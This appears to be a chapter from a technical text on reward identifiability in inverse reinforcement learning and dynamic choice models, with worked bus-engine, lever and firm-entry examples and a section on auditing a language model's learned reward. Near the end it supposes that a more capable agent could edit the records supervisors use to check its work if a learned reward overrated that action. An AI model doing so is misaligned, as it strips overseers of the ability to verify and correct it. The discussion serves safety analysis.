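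Setting every V(s) to zero gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the extreme example from the comparison with imitation. This reward fits the behavior because each action value is then log π(a|s), so S is the sum of the probabilities and V(s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. This works whatever the true reward is, so a perfect fit to behavior is no evidence that the reward is right.

Here are four reward functions for the bus manager, with γ = 0.9. All of them predict that the manager keeps new engines 90% of the time and old ones 50%.

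| Reward function | Keep new | Replace new | Keep old | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −3.65 | −2.20 | −3.65 |
| Log of the choice probabilities | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Assuming that keeping costs nothing | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Assuming that replacing costs nothing | 3.65 | 0 | 1.45 | 0 |

### Why shaping seems to survive new dynamics in one theorem and not in another

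Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies under any transition dynamics. Rawat and Rust write that it stops preserving behavior once the dynamics change. Both claims are correct because the two papers express the reward differently.

In the 1999 theorem, the reward can depend on the next state, and the shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for whichever next state occurs. Along any path, successive terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all paths from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, whatever dynamics produced the paths.

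Rawat and Rust write the reward as r(s,a), without the next state, so the shaping term has to average over next states using the dynamics at the time the data were collected. In the table, the log reward for replacing an old engine is −0.69, which is the true cost of 3.65 offset by a credit of 2.95 that depends on having a new engine next month. If the supplier starts sending worn-out engines, the credit should fall to 1.50, the same as for keeping the old engine. When the reward includes the next state, the credit does fall, and the model correctly predicts that the manager will now keep 81% of old engines. With r(s,a), the credit stays at 2.95 and the prediction stays at 50%.

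Letting the learned reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that behavior then identifies even less about the reward, because choices depend only on the average reward over the possible next states. Suppose a fifth of replacement engines had always been duds. A reward of −3.65 for every replacement would fit the records, but so would −1.65 for a good engine and −11.65 for a dud. The 1999 theorem's guarantee applies when an engineer adds a shaping term to a reward they already know, not when a learner infers the reward from behavior.

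### When the data are enough

Skalse and colleagues offer a test in the spirit of Marschak's maxim. The data are enough for a particular use if every reward function that fits them leads to the same answer for that use.

Suppose the bus company wants to automate the decision with a system that has no private reasons like the manager's. Under all four rewards in the table, the system's best policy is to keep every new engine and replace every old one. Any other reward that fits the records gives the same best policy, because shaping preserves the best actions. The records are therefore enough for this use as long as the dynamics stay the same. If the company instead wants to know how much more an old engine costs to run than a new one, the four rewards give 2.20, 0.59, 0 and 2.20. Other potentials can give any number, positive or negative, so the company can't learn the difference from the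 records.

To apply the test, a team can look for two rewards that fit the data equally well but disagree as much as possible about the answer. If the disagreement is too large, a better algorithm won't reduce it. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous. For example, if a team first estimates action probabilities, no later step can recover information that those probabilities leave out.

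The next table gives their results for several kinds of data, along with the case of comparing answers to a prompt. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and "softmax" means errors follow the softmax rule with a known amount of noise. The first two rows assume the records cover every state.

| Unlimited data | What they identify | What they leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices, with every best action taken sometimes | Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
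| Softmax choices | Differences in action value within each state | A potential for each state |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Differences in return | Potentials, if all starting states share the same one |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments, down to one step against none | The reward of every possible step | Nothing, for possible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The order of the returns | At least the scale, and the same potentials |
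| Softmax comparisons of answers to the same prompt | Differences in reward between those answers | A constant for each prompt |

People who make errors provide more information than people who don't. A manager who always replaced old engines would show only that replacing was better, while one who replaces them 90% of the time shows how much better. The first row also assumes that the expert takes every best action at least occasionally. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good.

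The extra information comes from the assumed pattern of errors, though. If people err in some other way, the learner will still get precise reward differences, but they will be wrong.

Error-free comparisons can also give too little information for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to an outcome worth 5, and another leads to a coin flip between outcomes worth 0 and x. A person who ranks the three outcomes perfectly will put x above 5 and 5 above 0 whether x is 6 or 20, but the coin flip is better only if x is more than 10. Asking people to compare gambles would show which action is better, and Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons identify returns except for their scale and an added constant.

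Combining two kinds of data helps if each can identify something about the reward that the other can't. But most of the data sources studied leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so observing the same person in several environments is more promising than collecting another kind of data in the original one.

### The constant for each prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. This is potential shaping with no next state. The count is also the same, since X prompts with A possible answers each have AX rewards but only (A−1)X independent differences.

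Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same gap. It starts from a standard result about training that maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a starting model π₀. The best policy π multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), then divides by a number Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward of answer y to prompt x gives

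r(x,y) = λ·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison, and DPO never estimates it.

Rawat works through an engine problem with different numbers, treating mileage as the prompt and "keep" or "replace" as the answers. The true reward for keeping the engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. Dropping the last term changes these to 0.24 and 0.30. The gap between keeping and replacing is still exactly right at each mileage, but keeping now looks better at high mileage than at low.

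The constants don't affect which answer is best for a given prompt, or which policy is best in training with the KL penalty, but they matter to a team that wants to withhold answers scoring below some cutoff or find the prompts a chatbot handles worst. They can also add to reward error without adding to regret, because scoring every answer to a prompt 5 points too high doesn't change the choice among them.

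More constants can be unidentified if the comparisons don't connect all the answers. If people compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, adding a constant to the reward of every answer in one group doesn't change any predicted choice. The data then may not identify even the best answer to the prompt, unless the team assumes something that links the two groups, such as a reward that depends on a few shared features.

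### Anchor actions

Econometricians often supply the X missing restrictions by assuming that one action in each state, called the anchor action, has a known payoff. Kang explains that in Rust's bus study the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher takes as given.

Suppose a researcher sets the payoff of replacing to zero for both engines. The softmax rule then gives

log π(replace|s) = γ·V(new) − V(s)

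For a new engine this is −2.30 = 0.9·V(new) − V(new), so V(new) is 23.0. For an old one it is −0.69 = 0.9·23.0 − V(old), so V(old) is 21.4. The formula for r(s,a) then gives 3.65 for keeping a new engine and 1.45 for keeping an old one, as in the last row of the rewards table. With stochastic dynamics the steps are the same, but the equations contain averages. Kang proves that these equations always have exactly one solution.

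A payoff of zero is wrong because replacing an engine costs 3.65. The error is the same in both states, so all four estimated rewards are 3.65 too high, but the differences between them are correct. If the researcher enters the actual price, the levels are correct too.

The researcher might instead assume that keeping an engine costs nothing. That is correct for a new engine but wrong by 2.20 for an old one, and it leads to the strange result that replacing an old engine brings a positive reward of 0.53. If a better oil halved the running cost of old engines, the manager would keep 84% of them instead of 50%. The model with the wrong anchor predicts no change, because halving a running cost of zero leaves it at zero.

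Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right in that the model can still fit any behavior, but this also means no behavior in the original setting can show that the anchor is wrong. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) describes the anchor as a strong assumption that econometricians need because they want the exact reward. It says inverse reinforcement learning needs only a weaker assumption because its goal is to find a set of rewards that fit.

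The best anchors have some evidence behind them besides the choices themselves. A purchase price is one example. Another comes from the study of serial fiction and paywalls, which assumed that a reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it. This is plausible, although quitting may have value for a reader who leaves to start a better story.

Other restrictions have the advantage that observed behavior can show them to be false. One is that the reward depends only on the state. This can't be true of the bus manager. Each action leads to the same next state whatever engine the bus has now, so with a state-only reward the manager would keep new and old engines equally often, which the manager doesn't do. The method that taught the damaged ant to crawl relies on this restriction for its guarantee of recovering the reward, and Kang lists three further conditions, including deterministic dynamics.

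A formula with few parameters can also be tested against the data. With a hundred grades of mileage, there are a hundred choice probabilities. If the running cost rises in a straight line from zero and replacing always costs the same, the formula has only two parameters to fit all of them. A poor fit would show that something in the model is wrong, though not which part.

### Recovering a language model's reward from its outputs

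Some researchers now use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what a language model's training has led it to pursue. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) object in *The Alignment Auditor* that earlier attempts produced a single, possibly overconfident reward estimate, even though many rewards fit the data. They instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards.

They first trained a language model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so that they had a known answer to check against. They then collected pairs of 20-token continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's continuation as the preferred one. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features that a fixed neural network extracts from the text. Before seeing any data, they gave each weight a bell-shaped distribution centred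 on zero. They added the pairs in several rounds, starting each round from the distribution the previous one produced.

Treating these pairs as preferences is well justified if training has reached its optimum. The trained model's probability for each answer is then the original's times e^(r/λ), up to the constant for the prompt. If we see one answer from each model without knowing which is which, the odds that the first came from the trained model are e^((r₁−r₂)/λ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards measured in units of λ, so unlimited pairs would identify reward differences between answers to the same prompt. If training stopped early or went wrong, the inferred reward describes how the model's behavior changed, which may not match the reward its trainers used.

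Bou and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the continuation, which removes the constant for each prompt. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity, since a slur is usually toxic whatever came before it. It would be hard to defend for helpfulness, because "yes" can be a good answer to one question and a terrible one to another.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the overall spread of the distribution, and take a steady fall from round to round as evidence that non-uniqueness is shrinking. This can mislead when features vary together. Suppose the less toxic continuation in every pair is also the shorter one, by a matching amount. The pairs then identify the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the pairs fix the sum to within 0.1, each weight should still have a standard deviation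 of about 0.7. But Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution by treating the weights as independent, which gives about 0.1. The auditor would see near certainty about two weights that the data can't separate. Their distribution should therefore be more trustworthy for the combinations of features that vary in the data than for individual weights.

As a further check, they retrain the original model on the average inferred reward and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, this is good evidence that the inferred reward suffices for one use, detoxifying that model on similar prompts. But a reward that penalized both toxic and long continuations might pass the same check.

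*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for treating all preference pairs equally, and proposes to identify failures and build them into the fitting objective. The stated benefits are sharper estimates, greater stability, and less non-identifiability. The first two are plausible, because some pairs are more informative than others when data is limited. But two rewards that give every pair the same probability also get the same score under any weighting of the pairs. Reweighting can therefore change which reward the method picks among those that fit the data, but only new kinds of pairs or new assumptions can rule any of them out.

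## Check whether the answer holds in the deployment setting

Two rewards that fit the same records equally well can agree about one change to the setting and disagree completely about another.

Suppose people enter a room with two levers. Lever 1 leads to state A, which is worth 1, and lever 2 leads to state B, which is worth 0. The episode then ends. A comes one step after the pull, so with a discount factor of 0.9, lever 1 is worth 0.9 more than lever 2. If people choose by a softmax rule with the usual temperature of 1, they pull lever 1 71% of the time.

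A learner infers a different reward from their choices, one that gives 0.9 for pulling lever 1 and nothing for either state. Call this the lever reward and the true one the state reward. Both rewards make lever 1 worth 0.9 more, so both predict 71%. The lever reward is a potential-shaped version of the state reward, with a potential of 1 on state A. A learner would also get the lever reward by assuming that people care only about immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume this.

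Now someone swaps the wiring so that lever 1 leads to B and lever 2 leads to A. People still want to reach A, so they pull lever 1 only 29% of the time, but the lever reward still predicts 71%. An agent that maximises the lever reward pulls lever 1 every time, ends up in B, and loses the full 0.9. Its normalised regret rises from 0 to 1, although the learned reward has not changed.

If the wiring stays the same and someone adds a bonus of 0.5 for pulling lever 2, using the lever reward does no harm. Lever 1's advantage shrinks to 0.4 under both rewards, so the predicted share of people pulling lever 1 is 60% either way. The table gives this share after several changes.

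| Change | State reward (true) | Lever reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Add 0.5 for pulling lever 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Double every payoff | 86% | 86% |
| Double only the payoffs for pulling levers | 71% | 86% |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.5 | 62% | 71% |
| Swap the wiring | 29% | 71% |

### Which changes are safe

In economics, a counterfactual is a forecast for conditions nobody has observed. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when a researcher can use any reward that fits the data and get the same counterfactual.

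Their test follows from the formula for a reward that fits, r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]. Collect the rewards for action a in all states into a list r_a, and write F_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. The formula becomes

r_a = log π_a + (I − γF_a)·V

where I is the identity matrix. Pick any action J as a reference, solve its equation for V, and substitute the result into the equations for the other actions:

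r_a = A_a·r_J + log π_a − A_a·log π_J, where A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

The data determine everything on the right except r_J. Now suppose a change multiplies each r_a by a matrix H_a, adds a list of fixed amounts g_a, and turns A_a into Ã_a. The new behavior must satisfy the same equation with the new quantities. The unknown r_J drops out of it exactly when

H_a·A_a = Ã_a·H_J

for every action a other than J.

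The fixed amounts don't appear in this condition, so a fixed addition is always safe if the researcher knows its size in advance. Multiplying every payoff by the same number is also safe, because the number cancels, and so is raising every payoff by the same amount, because that affects no choice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among changes that rescale, mix or add to payoffs, only these are safe whatever the dynamics. Any other change is safe only if the dynamics satisfy the condition, and they usually don't.

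In the bus example, the accuracy of a forecast can depend on how the researcher applies a change in cost. Suppose the cost of replacing an engine rises by 10%, from 3.65 to 4.01. A researcher who adds 0.36 to the fitted cost will correctly forecast, with any of the four fitted rewards in the earlier table, that the manager now keeps 57% of old engines instead of 50%. A researcher who multiplies the fitted cost by 1.1 gets 57% from the true reward, 52% from the log of the choice probabilities, 49% from the reward that assumes keeping costs nothing, and 50% from the one that assumes replacing costs nothing. The 49% forecast moves in the wrong direction because, under that reward, replacing an old engine is a benefit, and the multiplication makes it larger. Rust's original study varied the replacement cost to trace out the demand for engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if we read this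 as a percentage change, the answer depends on the assumptions Rust used to identify the reward.

Removing an action is safe if the remaining actions still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Potential shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, even when fewer actions are available. Sometimes removing an action also removes states. For example, if no firm can enter a market, the state of being in that market disappears. Whether the forecast is safe then depends on how the probability of reaching the removed states is redistributed, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that it is still safe in a common type of model, where the state consists of the previous action and outside conditions that no action affects.

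The forecast is much harder to trust when an action is added. It is safe only if the new action's payoff and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those of the existing actions, with the same weights for both. The full condition lets the weights vary between states but adds an extra term. Suppose the room gets a third lever that leads to A or B with equal chance, and pulling it is worth the average of pulling the other two. Both rewards then give it a value of 0.45 and predict that 31% of people will pull it. But if the third lever always leads to A and pulling it is worth as much as pulling lever 2, the state reward predicts 42% and the lever reward predicts 22%.

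If only the dynamics change, the answer holds only when A_a = Ã_a, which is rare. A change in the discount factor raises the same problem. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit the result on dynamics to earlier papers and add an exception. Many applied models split the state into a part that people's actions affect and a part they don't, such as market demand. If the researcher has the right formula for how demand affects profits, and the data vary enough to fit it, forecasts still hold under a different pattern of demand.

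Problems without later steps are easier because they have no dynamics to get wrong. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, it is safe to add a known bonus to some answers or block others. It isn't safe to add new answers or to multiply the rewards of different answers by different amounts.

Forecasting welfare requires more than forecasting behavior. Suppose that everyone in the room dislikes pulling levers, which lowers their payoff by 1 whichever lever they pull. They make the same choices as people who don't mind. If someone doubles every payoff, both groups pull lever 1 86% of the time. But by the formula V = log S, the people who don't mind gain 0.71, while the people who dislike it lose 0.29 because the doubling also lowers their payoff by another 1 whichever lever they pull. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' extra condition for forecasting welfare holds, for example, if the change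 leaves the reference action's payoffs and transitions alone. Forecasts of both welfare and behavior remain correct if the change adds fixed amounts to the payoffs.

### An entry subsidy and a fertilizer tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues' first application simulates a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. The researcher knows the firm's variable profits but not these three numbers, and has to assume a value for one of them. Researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, with little evidence.

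If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, the fitted entry cost is −0.5, which amounts to a payment for entering. This is another case of potential shaping. A firm that enters gains an asset it can sell for 10 one period later, which is worth 9.5 at the model's discount factor of 0.95, and the fitted reward counts that value at entry. If the researcher sets the fixed cost to zero instead, the entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. All three versions imply exactly the same behavior.

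An inactive firm enters 73.0% of the time when demand is low. The table shows the forecasts of that figure under four changes.

| Change | True reward | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the entry cost by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Cut the entry cost by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Make all demand levels equally likely | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Use the entry cost of a more profitable market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

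The first two subsidies are actually identical, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But in the two wrong models, the 10% subsidy becomes a small tax (10% of −0.5) or an enormous subsidy (10% of 113.5). Their welfare forecasts are even worse: they predict a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 89.8 for an inactive firm in a low-demand market, when the 10% subsidy really adds 5.5 to the firm's value. The model with the fixed cost set to zero also predicts that an active firm facing medium demand will stay in the market only 0.4% of the time, compared with the true figure of 70%. In that model, the firm does better by leaving and collecting the subsidy again when it returns.

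The third row changes the dynamics without doing any damage. Only demand moves differently, and the researcher knew how demand affects profits.

The second application uses real data on farmland in up to 515 American counties. Each year a landowner decides whether to plant crops, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of use. Kalouptsidi and colleagues fitted the model twice. The first version assumes, as earlier work did, that an owner who doesn't plant has no switching cost or benefit. The second drops this assumption and uses the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner. They tested the assumption against the price data and rejected it.

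Both versions give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by nearly 6%. But their predictions differ for a change, similar to a fertilizer tax, that raises the cost of replanting a field by a tenth of the benefit of having left it fallow for a year. The first version predicts 32% more cropland, and the second predicts 16% less.

The first version gets the sign wrong because it can't represent the benefits of fallow land. In it, planting costs an average of $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year off, so leaving a field fallow seems to do harm, and a tax proportional to the benefit becomes a subsidy. In the second version the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, which is more plausible because a rested field should need less fertilizer. However, the second version assumes that land sells for what it is worth to its owner, and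 the ranges around all these costs are wide. A government would still have to choose between the versions to tax fertilizer, though not if it wanted only the elasticity.

### One environment is not enough

A developer often wants a reward that works under any new dynamics, not just one particular change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a theorem from their earlier work that rules this out in general. For a learned reward to give the right policy throughout even a small region of possible dynamics, the learner must know the true reward up to a constant. One expert's behavior in one environment leaves a whole potential function undetermined, so it cannot guarantee exact transfer unless the developer restricts which rewards are possible.

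This theorem covers rewards that depend on the state and the action. Transfer is even harder if the reward can also depend on the next state, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows. When a fifth of the bus company's replacement engines were duds, its records fitted two different reward functions. One gave −3.65 for every replacement, and the other gave −1.65 for a good engine and −11.65 for a dud. If only a tenth of a new supplier's engines are duds, the average reward for a replacement stays at −3.65 under the first function but rises to −2.65 under the second.

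The expected reward in the new environment could also be any other number. Write g for the reward when the new engine is good and d for the reward when it is a dud. The old records imply only that 0.8g + 0.2d = −3.65. For any number X, some g and d satisfy both this equation and 0.9g + 0.1d = X, because the two equations are independent. The same argument works for any action whose transition probabilities change. So if they change for every action in every state, then for any policy there is a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly and makes that policy the best one in the new environment. No learning algorithm can solve this problem with more records from the old environment.

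The argument needs extreme rewards when the change is small. In the engine example, g and d have to move 10 further apart to move the average by 1. If the developer can credibly limit the size of the reward, a small change in the dynamics can do only limited harm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a result of this kind for rewards that depend on the state and action. A reward learned from one expert causes little loss in an environment close enough to the original, and the possible loss grows as the environments become more different. A route planner that learned from June traffic should cope with July, but the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for January.

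Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which would rule out the lever reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under this assumption, one expert is enough if the expert's state-to-state transition matrix minus the identity has nearly full rank. They show that random transition matrices almost always meet this condition. But the condition looks too weak. Suppose the state includes the weather. A driver's choices don't affect whether it rains, so they can't reveal how much the driver dislikes rain. The weather can still move through all its states in a way that satisfies the condition. The learned reward would then fail in a setting where the driver can wait for the rain to stop or choose a drier route.

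### Observing people in more than one environment

A more reliable remedy is to watch people with the same reward act under different dynamics. In the lever room, let x be the extra reward for pulling lever 1 rather than lever 2, and y the extra reward for reaching A rather than B. The original records show that

x + 0.9y = 0.9

If the learner can also watch people after someone has swapped the wiring, and they pull lever 1 in 29% of cases, then

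x − 0.9y = −0.9

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is the state reward. If people had kept pulling lever 1 in 71% of cases, the solution would have been x = 0.9 and y = 0, which is the lever reward.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two environments with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, provided that they differ in the right way. For dynamics, a 2022 paper by Paul Rolland and colleagues turned this into a rank condition, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state as

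rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ hold the two sets of transition probabilities, and E is a matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. From either environment alone, the learner cannot detect |S| independent changes to the reward, one for each state's potential. Adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both environments, and under the rank condition it is the only such change.

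A rank condition can hold but be so close to failing that a finite record may not be enough to tell two rewards apart. Suppose that instead of swapping the wiring, someone makes each lever lead to the wrong state 5% of the time. The condition for telling x and y apart still holds, but people would pull lever 1 in 69.2% of cases under the state reward and 71.1% under the lever reward. A learner would need roughly 2,400 pulls for those figures to differ by two standard errors, compared with about five if the wiring were fully swapped.

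Cao and colleagues warned that the equations can be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated behavior become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how severe this can be with a two-state example in which the expert wants to be in state 1. In both training environments, the expert's actions have almost no influence on the next state. The rank condition holds, yet the negative of the true reward explains both sets of behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, an agent with the learned reward tries to avoid the state the expert wanted to be in.

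They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The undetectable changes in each environment form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, and the angle between two such subspaces measures how different the environments are for the purpose of learning. The first of these so-called principal angles is always zero, because of the shared constant, so the second one, θ, is what counts. If both experts' behavior is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the true loss from using that reward under any dynamics is at most

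ε̂ / (η·σ·sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ depend on the choice noise and the range of possible rewards. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The formula is more useful for choosing environments than as a guarantee. With softmax noise, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no bigger than the noise, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. They also tested transfer on a small grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They learned a reward from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then used it in a south wind and on a calm grid with relabelled actions. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger, which made the angle larger.

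If experts are hard to get and environments are easy to change, the learner can choose which environments to watch the expert in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a method for this. The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then works out how much the expert's behavior in each environment would change if the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain were different, and takes the next demonstration from the environment where behavior would change most. In the lever example, this learner would choose the full swap over the 5% version.

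Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. An environment outside that set can have an extra loss, caused by features of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this extra loss, and only a better set of environments can.

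In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In one test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. When it chose actively from the start, without a warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the expert is indifferent between the other squares.

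Their results also give a reason not to assume that a learned reward must transfer better than a copy of the behavior. They trained several methods on sets of ten environments that differed to varying degrees and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones.

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
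| Copying behavior from one environment | 0.200 |
| Learning a reward from one environment | 0.244 |

The reward learned in a single environment did worse than the copy. It still did worse when Villin and colleagues made the training environments equally different from one another, scoring 0.182 against 0.151 for the copy, where lower is better. These were simulated problems with only 20 states, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. Still, the advantage of learning a reward came from seeing several environments.

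All of these results assume that the expert's reward stays the same from one environment to the next. This is true of simulated experts because researchers program them that way, but people's preferences may change with the setting, as the commuters' might after a toll cut. If they do, a learner that treats choices in both settings as evidence about one reward will infer a reward that describes neither. A team can find out whether preferences were stable enough only by comparing forecasts with what people did after a real change, as economists have done with school choice in Boston.

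### Asking only for what the fitting rewards share

A team that can't observe a second environment can still calculate the exact difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that using the log of the choice probabilities as the reward gives this difference. That reward fits any behavior, whatever the true reward is. The true reward differs from it only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount.

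We can check this in the bus manager example, starting with a new engine and leaving out the manager's private reasons. Under the true reward, replacing every old engine has a value of −17.27 and never replacing one has a value of −19.78. Under the log reward, the values are −3.84 and −6.34. Without knowing which reward is true, we couldn't tell the value of either policy, but the difference between them is 2.51 under both rewards.

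The result also holds for a smaller set of actions, in line with Kalouptsidi and colleagues' finding that removing actions is safe. For example, a hospital could estimate how much its doctors would lose, by their own standards, if it stopped offering one treatment. Van der Laan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to put valid confidence intervals around such estimates even when flexible machine-learning methods are used to estimate the choice probabilities and the dynamics. Earlier methods usually offered flexible models or valid intervals, but not both.

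They note that the result generally fails under new dynamics. In the bus example, if every replacement engine now arrives worn out, replacing the engine every month is worse than never replacing it by 13.0 under the true reward, but the two policies have the same value under the log reward.

For new dynamics, the team needs an additional assumption, such as an anchor action. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how best to use the data once the team has made one. The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, but errors from the first step carry over into the second. The paper instead solves both problems together, which removes the main effect of one kind of error from the first step. With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, so the joint method makes better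 use of limited records but does not correct a wrong anchor.

### More capable agents have more actions

The results on added actions suggest a problem for AI systems that become more capable. An agent that can write software, persuade people or find security flaws has options that the people in its training data didn't have. In the theorem's terms, it resembles a decision maker with added actions, even if its environment is otherwise the same. This application to AI is an inference from theorems about choice models, and none of these papers tests it on advanced systems.

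Some of the new options would pass the test. An agent that books the same flights a person would have booked, only faster, is mostly recombining familiar actions with familiar results. But editing the records that supervisors use to check the agent's work resembles no mixture of the demonstrators' actions. Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can assign very different values to that action, and an agent that maximises one of them will take the action if its reward is high enough. In the earlier example with a thousand answers, learned reward A was harmless until a later version of the chatbot could produce the one answer that A overrated.

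Unlike adding actions, removing them is safe, so a developer can limit an agent to the kinds of action the demonstrators had available and allow new ones only as evidence about them comes in. This makes a capable agent less useful. It also works only if the old actions still have the same effects as before, which can change once other people and agents start reacting to the system.

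## Check the model of the human who supplied the data

Every result so far assumes a rule for how people turn preferences into choices, usually the softmax rule with a discount factor the learner knows. If people choose in some other way, more records won't correct the learned reward.

People don't always choose as the model assumes. They overestimate their control over chance, neglect later consequences, and mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Some mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, called misspecification, is therefore unavoidable, and a team has to find out how much harm its own could do.

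### Telling preferences from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a learner could infer people's preferences and biases together. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases. A pair fits the records if p(R) equals the observed policy. Many pairs fit even if the learner knows that policy perfectly.

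| Planner | Reward | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Acts from habit and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Always does what they least want |
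| Does what the true planner would do with the opposite reward | The true reward times −1 | Has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards |

Watching people in a second environment doesn't help here, although it separated the two rewards in the lever room. People in that room pulled the lever leading to A 71% of the time under either wiring, which could mean that they want A and usually choose well, or that they want B and usually choose badly.

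An agent's regret could be large whatever policy it follows. If R is the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, a policy π has a regret of max J − J(π) under R and J(π) − min J under −R. These add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half the gap or more. Each reward fits the records under some planner, so we can't use the records to rule out either one.

A wrong reward doesn't always lead to high regret, though. An agent that maximizes the reward of 1 for each observed action copies the person, so it has the same regret as the person.

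Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. The first three pairs in the table take only a few more lines than a program for the behavior itself, and no pair that fits can be much shorter than that. A realistic account needs more detail, such as why the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

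They argue for this last step without proving it. Also, their result for the reversed pair shows only that the two programs have similar lengths. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit difference in length gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity could therefore still favor the true pair over its reverse, but this isn't guaranteed.

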